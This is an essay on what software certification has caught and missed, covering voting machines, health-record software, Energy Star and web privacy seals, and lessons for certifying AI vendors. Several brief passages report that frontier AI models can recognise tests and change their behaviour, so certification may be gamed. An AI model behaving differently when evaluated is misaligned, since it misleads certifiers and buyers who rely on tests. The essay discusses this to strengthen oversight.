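# What Certification of Professional Software Has Caught and Missed, and What That Means for Certifying AI Vendors

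## What a certificate claims and how to tell whether it works

Certification is a statement by an authorised body that a product, a process or an organisation meets a standard, a set of written requirements. Governments and private bodies certify the software in voting machines, health records, medical devices, forensic instruments, security chips and aircraft. AI vendors, the companies that sell AI models or products built on them, can now obtain certificates too, and show them to customers who cannot easily judge the product for themselves.

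A hospital choosing software to read scans wants to know whether the software will miss tumours. A government agency that buys many such products wants to avoid testing each one itself. A court may need to know whether a program's output is reliable enough to serve as evidence or, after something has gone wrong, whether the buyer took reasonable care. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect credible outside audits to help show reasonable care, because an audit documents before any harm occurs that the buyer relied on a recognised independent check. Whether the product works is a separate question, and a certificate helps answer it only if someone competent examined the right thing recently enough.

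*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons" to AI. In its account, buyers cannot tell good systems from bad ones marketed in the same language, so they discount all claims equally, and a careful vendor cannot charge for its care. The paper argues for certification, which is a reason to read it with some caution, but its account of the market is plausible. That account also implies a test for certificates, since a certificate helps such a market only if bad products have trouble getting it.

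### From the standard to the certificate

Several organisations are usually involved in one certificate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the chain, which begins with the standard. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, so a maker cannot switch to steel even if steel would hold better. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible.

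A test laboratory then examines the product and reports what it measured, without a verdict. The certifier, which may own the laboratory, reviews the evidence, decides whether the product meets the standard and issues the certificate. If the manufacturer itself states that the product meets the standard, the document is a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps consider such declarations suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A buyer should therefore first check whether the certifier or the manufacturer signed the document.

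Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. Accreditation bodies themselves have little oversight except from each other. They attest to their own compliance with the international standard for accreditors, and peers from similar bodies may assess them. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global ACI, has managed the agreements under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a notice from the US accreditor ANAB.

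The last link is surveillance, which means checks made after a certificate is issued. The US Federal Communications Commission requires private certifiers of radio transmitters to recheck samples taken from suppliers or the marketplace and to report every year. Other schemes leave surveillance out, and some promise it but don't carry it out. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, promised to recertify its customers every year. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled the case.

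### Product, management system or developer

A product certificate covers a particular product, and for software it should name the version. Most people imagine this kind of certificate when they hear that something "is certified".

A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures. The best-known management-system standard is ISO 9001, on quality management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it but does not certify anyone. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by ISO and IAF, then the world association of accreditors, states that the certificate does not imply that a product is superior or that it meets any standard. Their *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, adds that a certified firm may still have to recall its products.

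The same limit applies to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a management-system certificate as evidence of a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, but not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) states that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, does not show that a system complies with the EU's AI Act.

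Such certificates still have some value. Under ISO 9001, a certified organisation should monitor its products, correct faults and look for their causes. A hospital could reasonably expect a vendor with this type of certificate to have a working procedure for bug reports, but the certificate would not show how many tumours the software misses.

The third possible object of certification is a whole developer, including its models, its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue for this scope for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a sound evaluation of one part can support a false conclusion about the whole. Thieves could steal a model that passed every test, and a model the company never releases can still do harm inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At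 the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even a very good audit of a developer would only partly answer the hospital's question, because a product's behaviour on a ward also depends on what another firm built around the model and how the staff use it.

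### How a defect escapes

An escaped defect is a fault in a certified product that the certification process missed. This can happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

A certified product can still have a fault that the standard doesn't cover. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not ensure electrical safety, however well the laboratory tests the cord. A software standard can have the same gap if, for instance, it requires encrypting patient data but not reading scans correctly. Widening the standard has a drawback, though. *Assessing AI*, Bogen's 2025 study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, finds that checks against a defined metric are good at forcing action, while broad exploration is better at finding unforeseen harms. Certifiers need something they can pass or fail, so they tend to favor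 the narrow check.

A test can also miss a fault that the standard covers, because a laboratory can try only a small sample of the inputs a program will receive. Examiners also differ in their judgments. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of evidence on audits in many fields, cites a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. For AI, Papakonstantinou and colleagues also point out that most evaluations examine a model's outputs in controlled settings, without the users, safeguards and working routines that shape the results in use.

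Test gaming means making a product pass a test without meeting the requirement the test is meant to check. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place. Gaming is easier with software, because a program can behave differently when it detects test conditions. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office on the efficiency label for appliances, relays findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that frontier AI models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. A vendor acting in good faith may therefore submit a model that games the test.

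Finally, a defect may arise after certification, when the vendor ships an update or attackers find a technique unknown to the test laboratory. This is staleness, a gap between what was certified and what is in use that opens when the product, the standard or the known threats change. For frontier AI, the gap can open fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks". They want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Bogen more modestly asks assessors to disclose which version they examined. Without that disclosure, a buyer cannot tell whether a certificate is stale.

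Capture makes these problems worse. A captured certifier or regulator serves the interests of those it certifies rather than of those who rely on the certificate. It may accept a narrow standard, test gently, overlook gaming and neglect surveillance. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, calls certifiers captured if they are paid by the companies they certify. That definition covers a large part of the certification industry, so it seems better to treat the fee as a motive for favouring those companies and to look for evidence that the certifier does so.

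There is a good deal of evidence that an auditor's financial interests and familiarity with a client can affect the audit. Among the studies that Raji and colleagues collect, car-emissions stations with more chances to sell other services to their customers were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. In a randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they audited. But an auditor who knows a complicated firm well also knows where to look, so the evidence for forcing clients to change auditors is mixed.

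### What counts as evidence

A certifier's successes are hard to see. If a laboratory finds a fault and the vendor repairs it before release, customers never encounter it and newspapers don't report it. Brundage and colleagues mention that government testers in the UK and US found safety problems in AI models and the developers fixed them before release, but outsiders know this only because those involved chose to publish it. Some vendors also repair faults before they apply because they expect the test, so even the laboratory has no record of those faults. Failures, however, become public. Neither a list of scandals nor the certifier's own count of what it caught is therefore a good measure of a certification scheme.

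The invented figures in this table show why. In this example, vendors submit 1,000 products and the test never rejects a sound one.

| | Products with a serious defect | Share of these the test catches | Rejected | Certified | Defective among the certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 300 | 40% | 120 | 880 | 180 (about 20%) |
| Strong test | 300 | 90% | 270 | 730 | 30 (about 4%) |
| Strong test, better products | 133 | 90% | 120 | 880 | 13 (about 1.5%) |

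If *d* is the share of products with a defect and *c* the share of defects the test catches, the defective share of certified products is *d*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *dc*). With 30% defective and a 40% catch rate, that is 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. Even this weak test lowers the risk from 30% to 20% for a buyer who insists on a certificate. But one certified product in five still has a serious defect, which is probably more than the hospital expected. Raising the catch rate to 90% reduces the defective share to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%.

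A rejection rate alone doesn't show how well a test works. A weak test on poor products and a strong test on better ones can both reject 120 of 1,000 applicants, even though one group of certified products is defective more than ten times as often as the other. TRUSTe (2006) used a rejection rate to defend itself against an early version of Edelman's study, writing that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements may be true, and the second suggests that the process had some effect, but neither gives the share of bad sites that passed.

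Laboratory discrepancy reports, which record the faults that testers found and vendors had to correct, are better evidence than a rejection rate alone because a reader can see how serious the faults were. They prove that the test catches some faults but cannot show which ones it missed.

Recalls and incident reports provide evidence from after certification. A recall proves that certification missed a fault if investigators can trace the fault to the version that passed. But the totals depend on people noticing harm and reporting it, so a low count may mean either that the products are good or that few users reported problems. Raji and colleagues note that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, but that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods complained less about bad streets.

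Independent re-examination of certified products comes closer to showing whether a certificate works. Edelman did this for web seals. He uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy products are more likely to receive it than untrustworthy ones. He then took safety ratings for about half a million websites from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up at each site with a new email address to count the junk mail and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. By these ratings, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

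Sites with the TRUSTe seal were therefore more likely to be bad than sites without it. In the invented example, even the weak test improves a buyer's odds because every vendor applies. On the web, worse sites seem to have sought the seal more eagerly, and TRUSTe did not stop enough of them. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email forms. BBBOnLine, a rival seal that examined applicants more closely, did better, with about 1% of its sites bad, but that figure rests on three sites out of 287, and the difference was not statistically significant.

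TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, and it had a point. SiteAdvisor measured software downloads and email volume, among other things, and TRUSTe's rules restricted neither. (Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that users cared about these things.) So some of what Edelman found came from gaps in TRUSTe's standard rather than careless checking. A re-examination has to separate the two before anyone can say what to repair.

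In field trials, investigators plant the defect themselves, so they know what the certifier should find. For its 2010 report, GAO set up four sham manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products for the Energy Star label. Fifteen received it, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme refused two, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended. Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20. Verification worked in two of those cases because Energy Star itself chose the firm that did the checking. In another, GAO got round the requirement by vouching for its own product's safety.

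The trial tested how well Energy Star caught fraud in applications, and GAO did not examine the checks on products already in shops. The trial found that for most products nobody verified the manufacturer's figures. By 2018, according to Carnahan and Phelps, Energy Star relied on independent third-party certification.

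## Voting machines in the United States

Voting machines are examined much more thoroughly than the appliances in GAO's Energy Star trial were. Laboratories read the source code, run mock elections and test the hardware against heat and power surges. They work under the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), an independent federal agency that Congress created in 2002. Four commissioners, split evenly between the two main parties, normally run the EAC. Its staff certify voting systems, meaning all the equipment and software used to define ballots, count votes and report results.

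Federal certification is voluntary under federal law, and each state decides how much to require. The EAC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Testing and Certification Program* (2023) reports that 12 states required full federal certification and 16 required the basic features in the 2002 law, such as a chance for voters to correct a ballot before casting it. Other states fell in between, for example by requiring tests in a federally accredited laboratory but no certificate.

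### From application to certificate

A manufacturer registers with the EAC and approaches an accredited laboratory. There were two in October 2022. Manufacturers told the auditors that they considered existing relationships, equipment already on site, availability and cost when choosing a laboratory. Before signing a contract, the manufacturer and the laboratory agree on the fee, the system to test and the requirements to test it against. The manufacturer pays the laboratory directly because the EAC believes it has no legal authority to collect the money itself. Edelman would call this capture, but European medical devices and a trial of auditors' pay in India provide better evidence on whether such payments distort results.

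The laboratory first checks that the product is finished, then writes a test plan. EAC staff compare the plan with the federal guidelines, which takes about two weeks. During testing, the laboratory generally holds a weekly meeting with the manufacturer and the EAC. If something fails, the manufacturer changes the system and submits it again. After testing, the laboratory sends the EAC a report and a recommendation, the staff review them, and the executive director decides whether to certify the system. The manufacturer must also deposit the certified version in an approved repository. People involved told the auditors that the process takes between six months and more than a year, and that minor modifications take one to four months.

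The EAC relies on the laboratory's evidence to judge whether testing was sufficient. The EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026), a letter to a laboratory, says that staff base this judgment on the test plan, the test cases, the material these produced and the final report.

Two federal agencies check the laboratories that test voting machines. The standards agency NIST assesses their technical competence every two years, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) makes its own visits before its commissioners vote on accreditation. In the summer of 2006, the EAC barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new machines. Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had done all the required tests. The public did not learn of this until The New York Times reported it in January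 2007. The EAC caught a bad laboratory, but voters were already using machines that Ciber had passed.

The inspector general called the EAC's process "robust" after an audit intended to describe the process, not to measure its results. The auditors read manuals, visited both laboratories and interviewed three of the 11 registered manufacturers, but did not re-examine any certified machines. Their verdict is therefore a poor guide to how many faults certification misses.

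In September 2022, the Election Assistance Commission's (EAC) certification programme for voting machines had a director, one specialist and two vacancies. By February 2023 it had five staff. In such a small team, one person might review a submission with nobody checking the work. One interviewee complained that the EAC was inconsistent in how it evaluated systems and how much detail it wanted in test reports. The Government Accountability Office had asked for more consistent reviews in 2008. The EAC had never formally assessed the programme's risks.

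Surveillance was weak too. The EAC Office of Inspector General had received a complaint about EAC stickers on uncertified equipment. The EAC could contact the manufacturer or the local authorities, but it lacked the capacity to make sure this wasn't happening elsewhere. It now has a field services programme that, according to EAC slides (2026), helps states verify the software on their machines and look into malfunctions.

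### What the laboratories catch

Outsiders can learn very little about the faults laboratories find. SLI Compliance, an accredited laboratory, tested VotingWorks's VxSuite 4.0 from December 2024 to June 2026. *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026) lists hundreds of test cases, including 177 on the documentation for each of the system's four components, 150 on hardware and 55 on "system integrity". The last group includes checks for unauthorised software and wireless connections.

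Bickley reports that all deficiencies in source code, documentation, hardware and functionality were corrected, but does not say how many there were or describe any of them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether they were misprints in a manual or errors in counting votes. The laboratory's detailed source-code results and test suites are in attachments marked proprietary, even though VotingWorks's code is open source. A published list of the deficiencies might also help other manufacturers avoid the same mistakes.

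SLI revised the report twice to address the EAC's comments before the EAC approved it. In *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026), Ben Adida, who heads VotingWorks, said the EAC was "very hands-on" throughout. He had little reason to belittle a certificate he had just obtained after nearly two years, but the revisions support his account.

### What escaped

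In 2007 California commissioned a security review of three voting systems already approved for use, and it found serious flaws in all of them. They had been tested under an older programme. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* dates the full federal programme from January 2007, so the review is mainly evidence of what the older programme missed.

Halderman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was one of the researchers, recalls that they found ways to infect Diebold's machines with software that could steal votes. California decertified the Diebold system, but Georgia used the same machines statewide until the end of 2019 without patching the flaws, and replaced them after a federal judge ordered it to. A state can thus overrule an earlier approval, but doing so protects only voters in that state.

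Georgia's new system used Dominion's ImageCast X, a ballot-marking device. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen and print a paper ballot, which a separate scanner counts. In 2020 the court hearing a lawsuit over Georgia's voting equipment gave the plaintiffs access to one of these devices, and Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University examined it for them. In about 12 person-weeks they found vulnerabilities in nearly every part exposed to an attacker. The most serious could let an attacker spread malicious software from a county's central election computer to all the county's touchscreens. CISA, the federal agency responsible for protecting election infrastructure, confirmed the vulnerabilities in June 2022.

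Accredited laboratories had tested the ImageCast X repeatedly, and the EAC and several states had certified it. Halderman reports that the EAC believes none of the flaws violated its certification requirements. If the EAC is right, the standard did not rule out these flaws, and stricter supervision of laboratories would not have fixed that.

The researchers also acted as attackers and looked for any way in, while a laboratory works through a list of requirements. Bogen's observation that broad exploration is better at finding unforeseen harms seems to hold here. Halderman argued in 2023 that certification should include penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. The defence authorisation act for 2026 now requires it for voting systems, according to the EAC slides.

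Dominion disputed how much the flaws mattered and, through its lawyers, hired MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) assumed that the attacks worked technically and assessed whether anyone could use them to change a Georgia election. MITRE judged all six attack scenarios "operationally infeasible". Five would affect only one device at a time and too few votes. The sixth could spread more widely but would require access to Dominion's software and hardware. MITRE had no access to Georgia's equipment and acknowledged that its assessment assumed "strict and effective controlled access" to that hardware and software.

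This assumption was already false for at least one Georgia county. Halderman pointed out in his reply that local insiders there had repeatedly given outsiders access in early 2021, and that the outsiders had copied the state's ImageCast X software and distributed it widely. More than 25 security experts asked MITRE to retract its review. Halderman was working for the plaintiffs and MITRE for the manufacturer, but CISA, which had no stake in the lawsuit, recommended mitigating the risks "as soon as possible".

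MITRE has a point that breaking into a machine in a laboratory is different from breaking into one in a polling place full of officials. That difference affects how likely an attack is, but it gives no reason to think that certification had dealt with the flaws. Neither Halderman nor MITRE knew of any evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election, but Halderman's examination could not have found traces of past attacks because the equipment contained no data from past elections.

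Certification tests can also miss ordinary bugs. In a local election in Williamson County, Tennessee, in October 2021, a source code error caused some of Dominion's certified scanners to treat valid ballots as provisional and leave them out of their totals. The tests had missed this defect, and unlike those in the ImageCast X, it can't be blamed on a gap in the standard, because counting valid ballots is the most basic thing a voting system has to do. A hand recount of the paper ballots protected the result.

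### Old software and an old standard

Dominion produced an update to address several of the ImageCast X flaws. It entered federal testing in October 2022, and the EAC certified it about five months later, on 16 March 2023. Georgia then announced that it would not install the update until after the November 2024 presidential election, which added about 20 months to the delay. Halderman suggested that the EAC decertify vulnerable versions once an update is available, which would give states a reason to install it promptly. Certified encryption software offers clearer cases of certification itself delaying a patch.

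In the meantime, Georgia planned to verify that the software on its machines had not changed. Such a check can help detect tampering, but Halderman noted that at best it would confirm that the machines were running the vulnerable version. Georgia was still using the system in 2026. Princeton CITP's *Georgia still using tragicomically insecure voting system* says that the state had not even applied Dominion's patches, and that the system's method of authenticating election files had been obsolete for decades.

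The EAC has begun to remove old certificates. Its April notice, *System End-of-Life Status* (2026), proposes systems for removal because they are "no longer supported and used". This keeps the list current but does little about a vulnerable version that counties still use in elections.

A voting system also starts to age as soon as it is certified. Bickley gives exact version numbers for dozens of outside programs in VxSuite 4.0, including the web browser Chromium, whose developers release security fixes every few weeks. Voting systems normally stay off the internet, so many of those fixes may not matter, but someone has to work out which ones do. Hardware ages too. In December 2025 the EAC approved replacements for a display, a backup power supply and a network switch in Hart InterCivic's systems, with no new software required, because the original parts were reaching the end of their lives.

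The standard took a long time to reach voters. The EAC adopted version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) in February 2021. In late 2022 it accredited the two laboratories to test against them, and on 7 July 2025 it certified the first system, Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0. Some of the people who spoke to the inspector general had expected no manufacturer to want to go first. By October 2026 the EAC listed four systems certified to the new guidelines: two versions of Verity Vanguard, Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 and VxSuite 4.0.

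Another large manufacturer, ES&S, had submitted two systems but did not yet have a certificate for either. According to ES&S's *VVSG FAQ*, its systems in use today are certified to VVSG 1.0, a standard from 2005, although the company says they have included technology compatible with version 2.0 for years.

Some evidence suggests that newer systems are better. Princeton CITP criticizes Dominion but considers some other manufacturers far ahead of it in protecting election files, citing Hart's Verity Vanguard as an example. But this is one feature of one product, and Hart might have improved it without the new standard.

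Further updates to the standard have stalled. In March 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to ban barcodes on ballots, require paper ballots that voters can verify, and have the EAC recertify existing systems under new standards. Courts blocked most of the order, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump's EAC firings threaten access for voters with disabilities, experts warn*. The EAC nevertheless began to address outdated software, after assuring election officials that it would not decertify any systems. *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?*, a critical opinion piece in Democracy Docket, quotes a commissioner who said that this effort began "in accordance with the president's order", but it also calls a policy on outdated software sound in theory and long overdue.

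In July 2026 Trump removed the three remaining commissioners. Just Security's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* explains that staff can continue to certify systems under the existing guidelines, and they certified VxSuite 4.0 in September. Without commissioners, the EAC cannot adopt VVSG 2.1, the next version, or hear appeals against decertification. It also cannot revoke a laboratory's accreditation, because the law requires a vote of the commission. The laboratories' certificates have had no expiry date since 2021, so if another laboratory proved as careless as Ciber, it would keep its accreditation. It is also unclear how the EAC will fit the new penetration tests into its requirements while nobody can change them.

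### Checking the result instead of the software

If voters have marked paper ballots, officials can check the result without trusting the software. In a risk-limiting audit, they inspect randomly chosen ballots by hand until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner really won or have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

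Suppose the scanners report that Ann beat Bob 55% to 45%, with 100,000 ballots cast, and officials choose a risk limit of 5%. In one common type of audit, they start with a score of 1. For each ballot they draw, they multiply the score by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 if the vote is for Ann and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if it is for Bob. They confirm Ann's win if the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the reported shares are correct, this takes about 600 ballots on average.

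If the software was wrong and the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If Bob really won, the average multiplier is below 1 and the 5% limit still holds. Officials will therefore usually end up counting all the ballots and find the mistake. The calculation is the same whether the error came from a bug or an attack, and whether or not a laboratory should have caught it.

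Close races require many more draws. With reported shares of 50.5% and 49.5%, the same method would take about 60,000 draws on average, so officials might as well count every ballot from the start.

The audit depends on the ballots showing what voters wanted, and a ballot-marking device makes this less certain. Georgia's ballots carried a QR code, which the scanners counted, and a text summary, which voters could read. If malicious software changed only the QR code, auditors could discover it by checking the text. If it changed both, the audit would confirm the wrong result, and only voters could notice the error. In a mock election run by Halderman and his students, the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 6% of voters reported it. When researchers observed voters in Georgia in November 2020, 51% barely glanced at their ballots even after poll workers had prompted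 them to check.

Some voting machine errors do not show up on paper ballots, so a recount cannot correct them. Princeton CITP gives the example of a touchscreen that displays an altered referendum question. The ballot correctly records the voter's answer, but the voter answered the wrong question. Halderman and Princeton CITP would both have most voters mark their ballots by hand, so that they do not rely on a touchscreen.

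Even a reliable paper record is useless unless someone audits it. MITRE was somewhat reassured that a risk-limiting audit could detect five of the six attacks. But Georgia required such an audit for only one contest every two years, according to Halderman's report to the court, which MITRE quotes. When Halderman wrote in 2023, Louisiana was using the ImageCast X for early voting with no paper record, so there was nothing to audit. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have called on all states to introduce risk-limiting audits by 2028.

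## Electronic health records in the United States

Doctors may buy uncertified records software, just as states may buy uncertified voting machines, but since 2009 the federal government has used financial incentives to influence that choice. *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), an account by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a programme of "financial carrots and sticks" that Congress enacted in 2009 to move doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic records.

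Supporters hoped electronic records would make care safer. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* cites a 1999 estimate that medical errors killed about 98,000 Americans a year, with medication problems the most frequent cause of preventable harm. When doctors order drugs by computer, the software can check each order against the patient's allergies and other medicines and warn the doctor before anyone gives the drug.

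To receive the incentive payments, a doctor or hospital had to use certified software and meet requirements for its "meaningful use". Choosing a vendor without a certificate therefore meant giving up federal money. By the end of 2023, over 96% of hospitals and about 78% of doctors in office practice were treating patients with the help of certified software, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

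The payments also gave buyers less reason to care whether a certificate was deserved, because a clinic could collect its money as long as the certificate existed. Its staff still had to work with the software, but they might not notice a missing function for years.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme. A vendor attests that its product meets the government's criteria, and an accredited private certifier then tests the product. The test scripts were public, so every vendor faced the same test and small companies did not have to guess what the certifier wanted. But vendors also knew in advance which inputs the certifier would try.

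### The eClinicalWorks case

eClinicalWorks was one of the country's largest vendors of records software. In a lawsuit, the government alleged that the company had hidden from its certifier that its product did not meet the requirements. One requirement concerned standardised drug codes, which allow different computer systems to refer to the same drug. The software was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program, a practice called hard-coding.

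If the allegation is true, this is a nearly pure case of test gaming. The standard covered the whole database, but the certifier tried only 16 codes, and the software handled all of them. A more careful certifier following the same script would have passed it too.

The government also alleged that the software did not log users' actions accurately, and that in some situations it failed to record orders for scans or to check whether a patient's drugs interacted dangerously. Customers could not move their data to another vendor's system as the rules required, which would have made it harder for an unhappy clinic to leave. MedCity News (2017) reported that the complaint also accused the company of paying customers at least $392,000 in kickbacks for promoting its product.

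The case reached court through the False Claims Act, which covers false requests for government money. Clinics that used the software claimed incentive payments on the basis that their technology met the certification requirements. The government argued that the software's deficiencies made those claims false and that eClinicalWorks had caused them, even if the clinics had acted in good faith.

The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, filed the suit, and the government later took it over. He received about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the settlement.

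In 2017 eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The company denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department states that there has been no finding of liability, so the hard-coding remains an allegation. The size of the settlement suggests that the company saw a real risk of losing, but the False Claims Act allows triple damages, so even a fairly confident defendant has reason to settle. The claim about the 16 codes is specific enough that anyone with the source code could check it.

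The number of known cases would be a poor estimate of how many vendors gamed the test. The certifier passed this software, and the allegations came to light through a lawsuit by Delaney, who was outside the certification process. Another vendor could have done the same thing without anyone suing. Ropes & Gray took the settlement as a sign that the Justice Department wanted much closer scrutiny of records software.

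### Why a secret random test is harder to game

Suppose a complete database has 10,000 drug codes (an invented figure) and a vendor's software supports only the 16 in the published test script. The software passes that script every time. If the certifier instead draws one code at random and keeps it secret until the test, the software will fail 99.84% of the time, because it lacks 9,984 of the 10,000 codes.

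Random draws can also catch gaps left by an honest vendor. Software that supports a share *p* of the codes fails at least one of *n* independent random draws with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. If it supports 95% of the codes and faces 16 draws, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

| Codes the software supports | Fails the published 16 | Fails 1 random draw | Fails 16 random draws | Fails 300 random draws |
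|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the published 16 of 10,000 | 0% | 99.84% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 95%, including the published 16 | 0% | 5% | 56% | almost 100% |
| 99%, including the published 16 | 0% | 1% | 15% | 95% |
| 99.9%, including the published 16 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 26% |

Sixteen random codes are therefore more than enough to expose hard-coding but too few to find small gaps reliably. A computer can check 300 codes almost as easily as 16, so the larger sample would add very little work for this requirement. It would add more where a person has to carry out each test by hand.

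Retests can undo much of the benefit. If a vendor whose database covers 95% of codes fails, adds the missing code and is retested on 16 new ones, it has about a 44% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing within three attempts is about 82%, although its database has barely improved. A certifier should therefore treat a failed test as evidence that other untested codes may be missing too and ask why that one was missing, or require a much larger sample on the next attempt.

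The certifier also has to decide how to sample the codes. If every code is equally likely to be drawn, the test measures how much of the database is missing. But the missing 5% might be obscure drugs that account for only one prescription in 1,000. Sixteen codes drawn in proportion to how often doctors prescribe them would then reveal the gap only 1.6% of the time. That test measures how often doctors will run into the problem, but it can easily miss a gap that matters to the few patients who need those drugs. A certifier could reasonably use both methods.

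The same arithmetic applies to functions that work only some of the time, which is what the government alleged about the drug-interaction checks. A function that fails in a random 5% of cases will still get through 16 trials without an error 44% of the time, so one successful demonstration is little evidence that it works reliably.

A certifier can keep the test codes secret and still test fairly. It can publish the requirement, the full list of codes and the method of drawing them, and hide only which codes it drew. This doesn't disadvantage an honest vendor, which has to support the whole list anyway.

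Random inputs would defeat a list of 16 memorised codes like eClinicalWorks's, but not a program that can detect when it is being tested, as some AI models can. In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, the health software expert Stanley Nachimson compares the company to Volkswagen because both found a way to beat a test. But Volkswagen's cars did so by detecting the conditions of an emissions test and running more cleanly until it ended. To catch software that detects tests, an examiner has to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use or measure ordinary use directly.

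### Testing the systems hospitals use

The Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals, has long tested records software inside hospitals, using a test designed by researchers at the University of Utah and Brigham and Women's Hospital. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* describes the test as a set of simulated patients and drug orders, which are entered into the hospital's own records system as if a doctor were treating someone. The designers based the orders on real incidents in which preventable drug errors seriously harmed or killed patients. The score measures how well the system detects the dangerous orders.

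The Leapfrog test measures how a vendor's product performs as a hospital has set it up, whereas a certifier examines the product itself. The warnings may depend on a drug database from another company and on which alerts the hospital has switched on. To separate the product from its use, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* ran the test on one company's drug database with everything enabled and compared the result with those of hospitals that used the database between 2017 and 2019. The fully enabled product scored 94%, but a busy hospital may not choose that configuration, since doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

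The study also reports that hospitals' scores on the test have risen consistently, overall and in each category of order. Certification may have contributed, but the trend alone is not enough to separate its effect from that of publicity. Leapfrog publishes results every year, and hospitals presumably do not want to look unsafe.

The score's ability to predict harm matters more than the trend. The study cites an earlier finding by Leung and colleagues of 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every 5% increase in the score. This supports the idea that the test measures something real, but the size of the effect is hard to take literally, because three such increases would leave only about 19% (0.57³) of the original injuries. Hospitals with better scores probably also differ in other ways, such as having more pharmacists or better-trained staff.

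*National Trends* cites a 2012 report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which found that adopting electronic records had not brought the expected improvement in medication safety. This gave reason to doubt that certified records alone would make patients much safer. The later gains in test scores are encouraging, but they came after hospitals had bought the software and while outsiders were measuring what it did.

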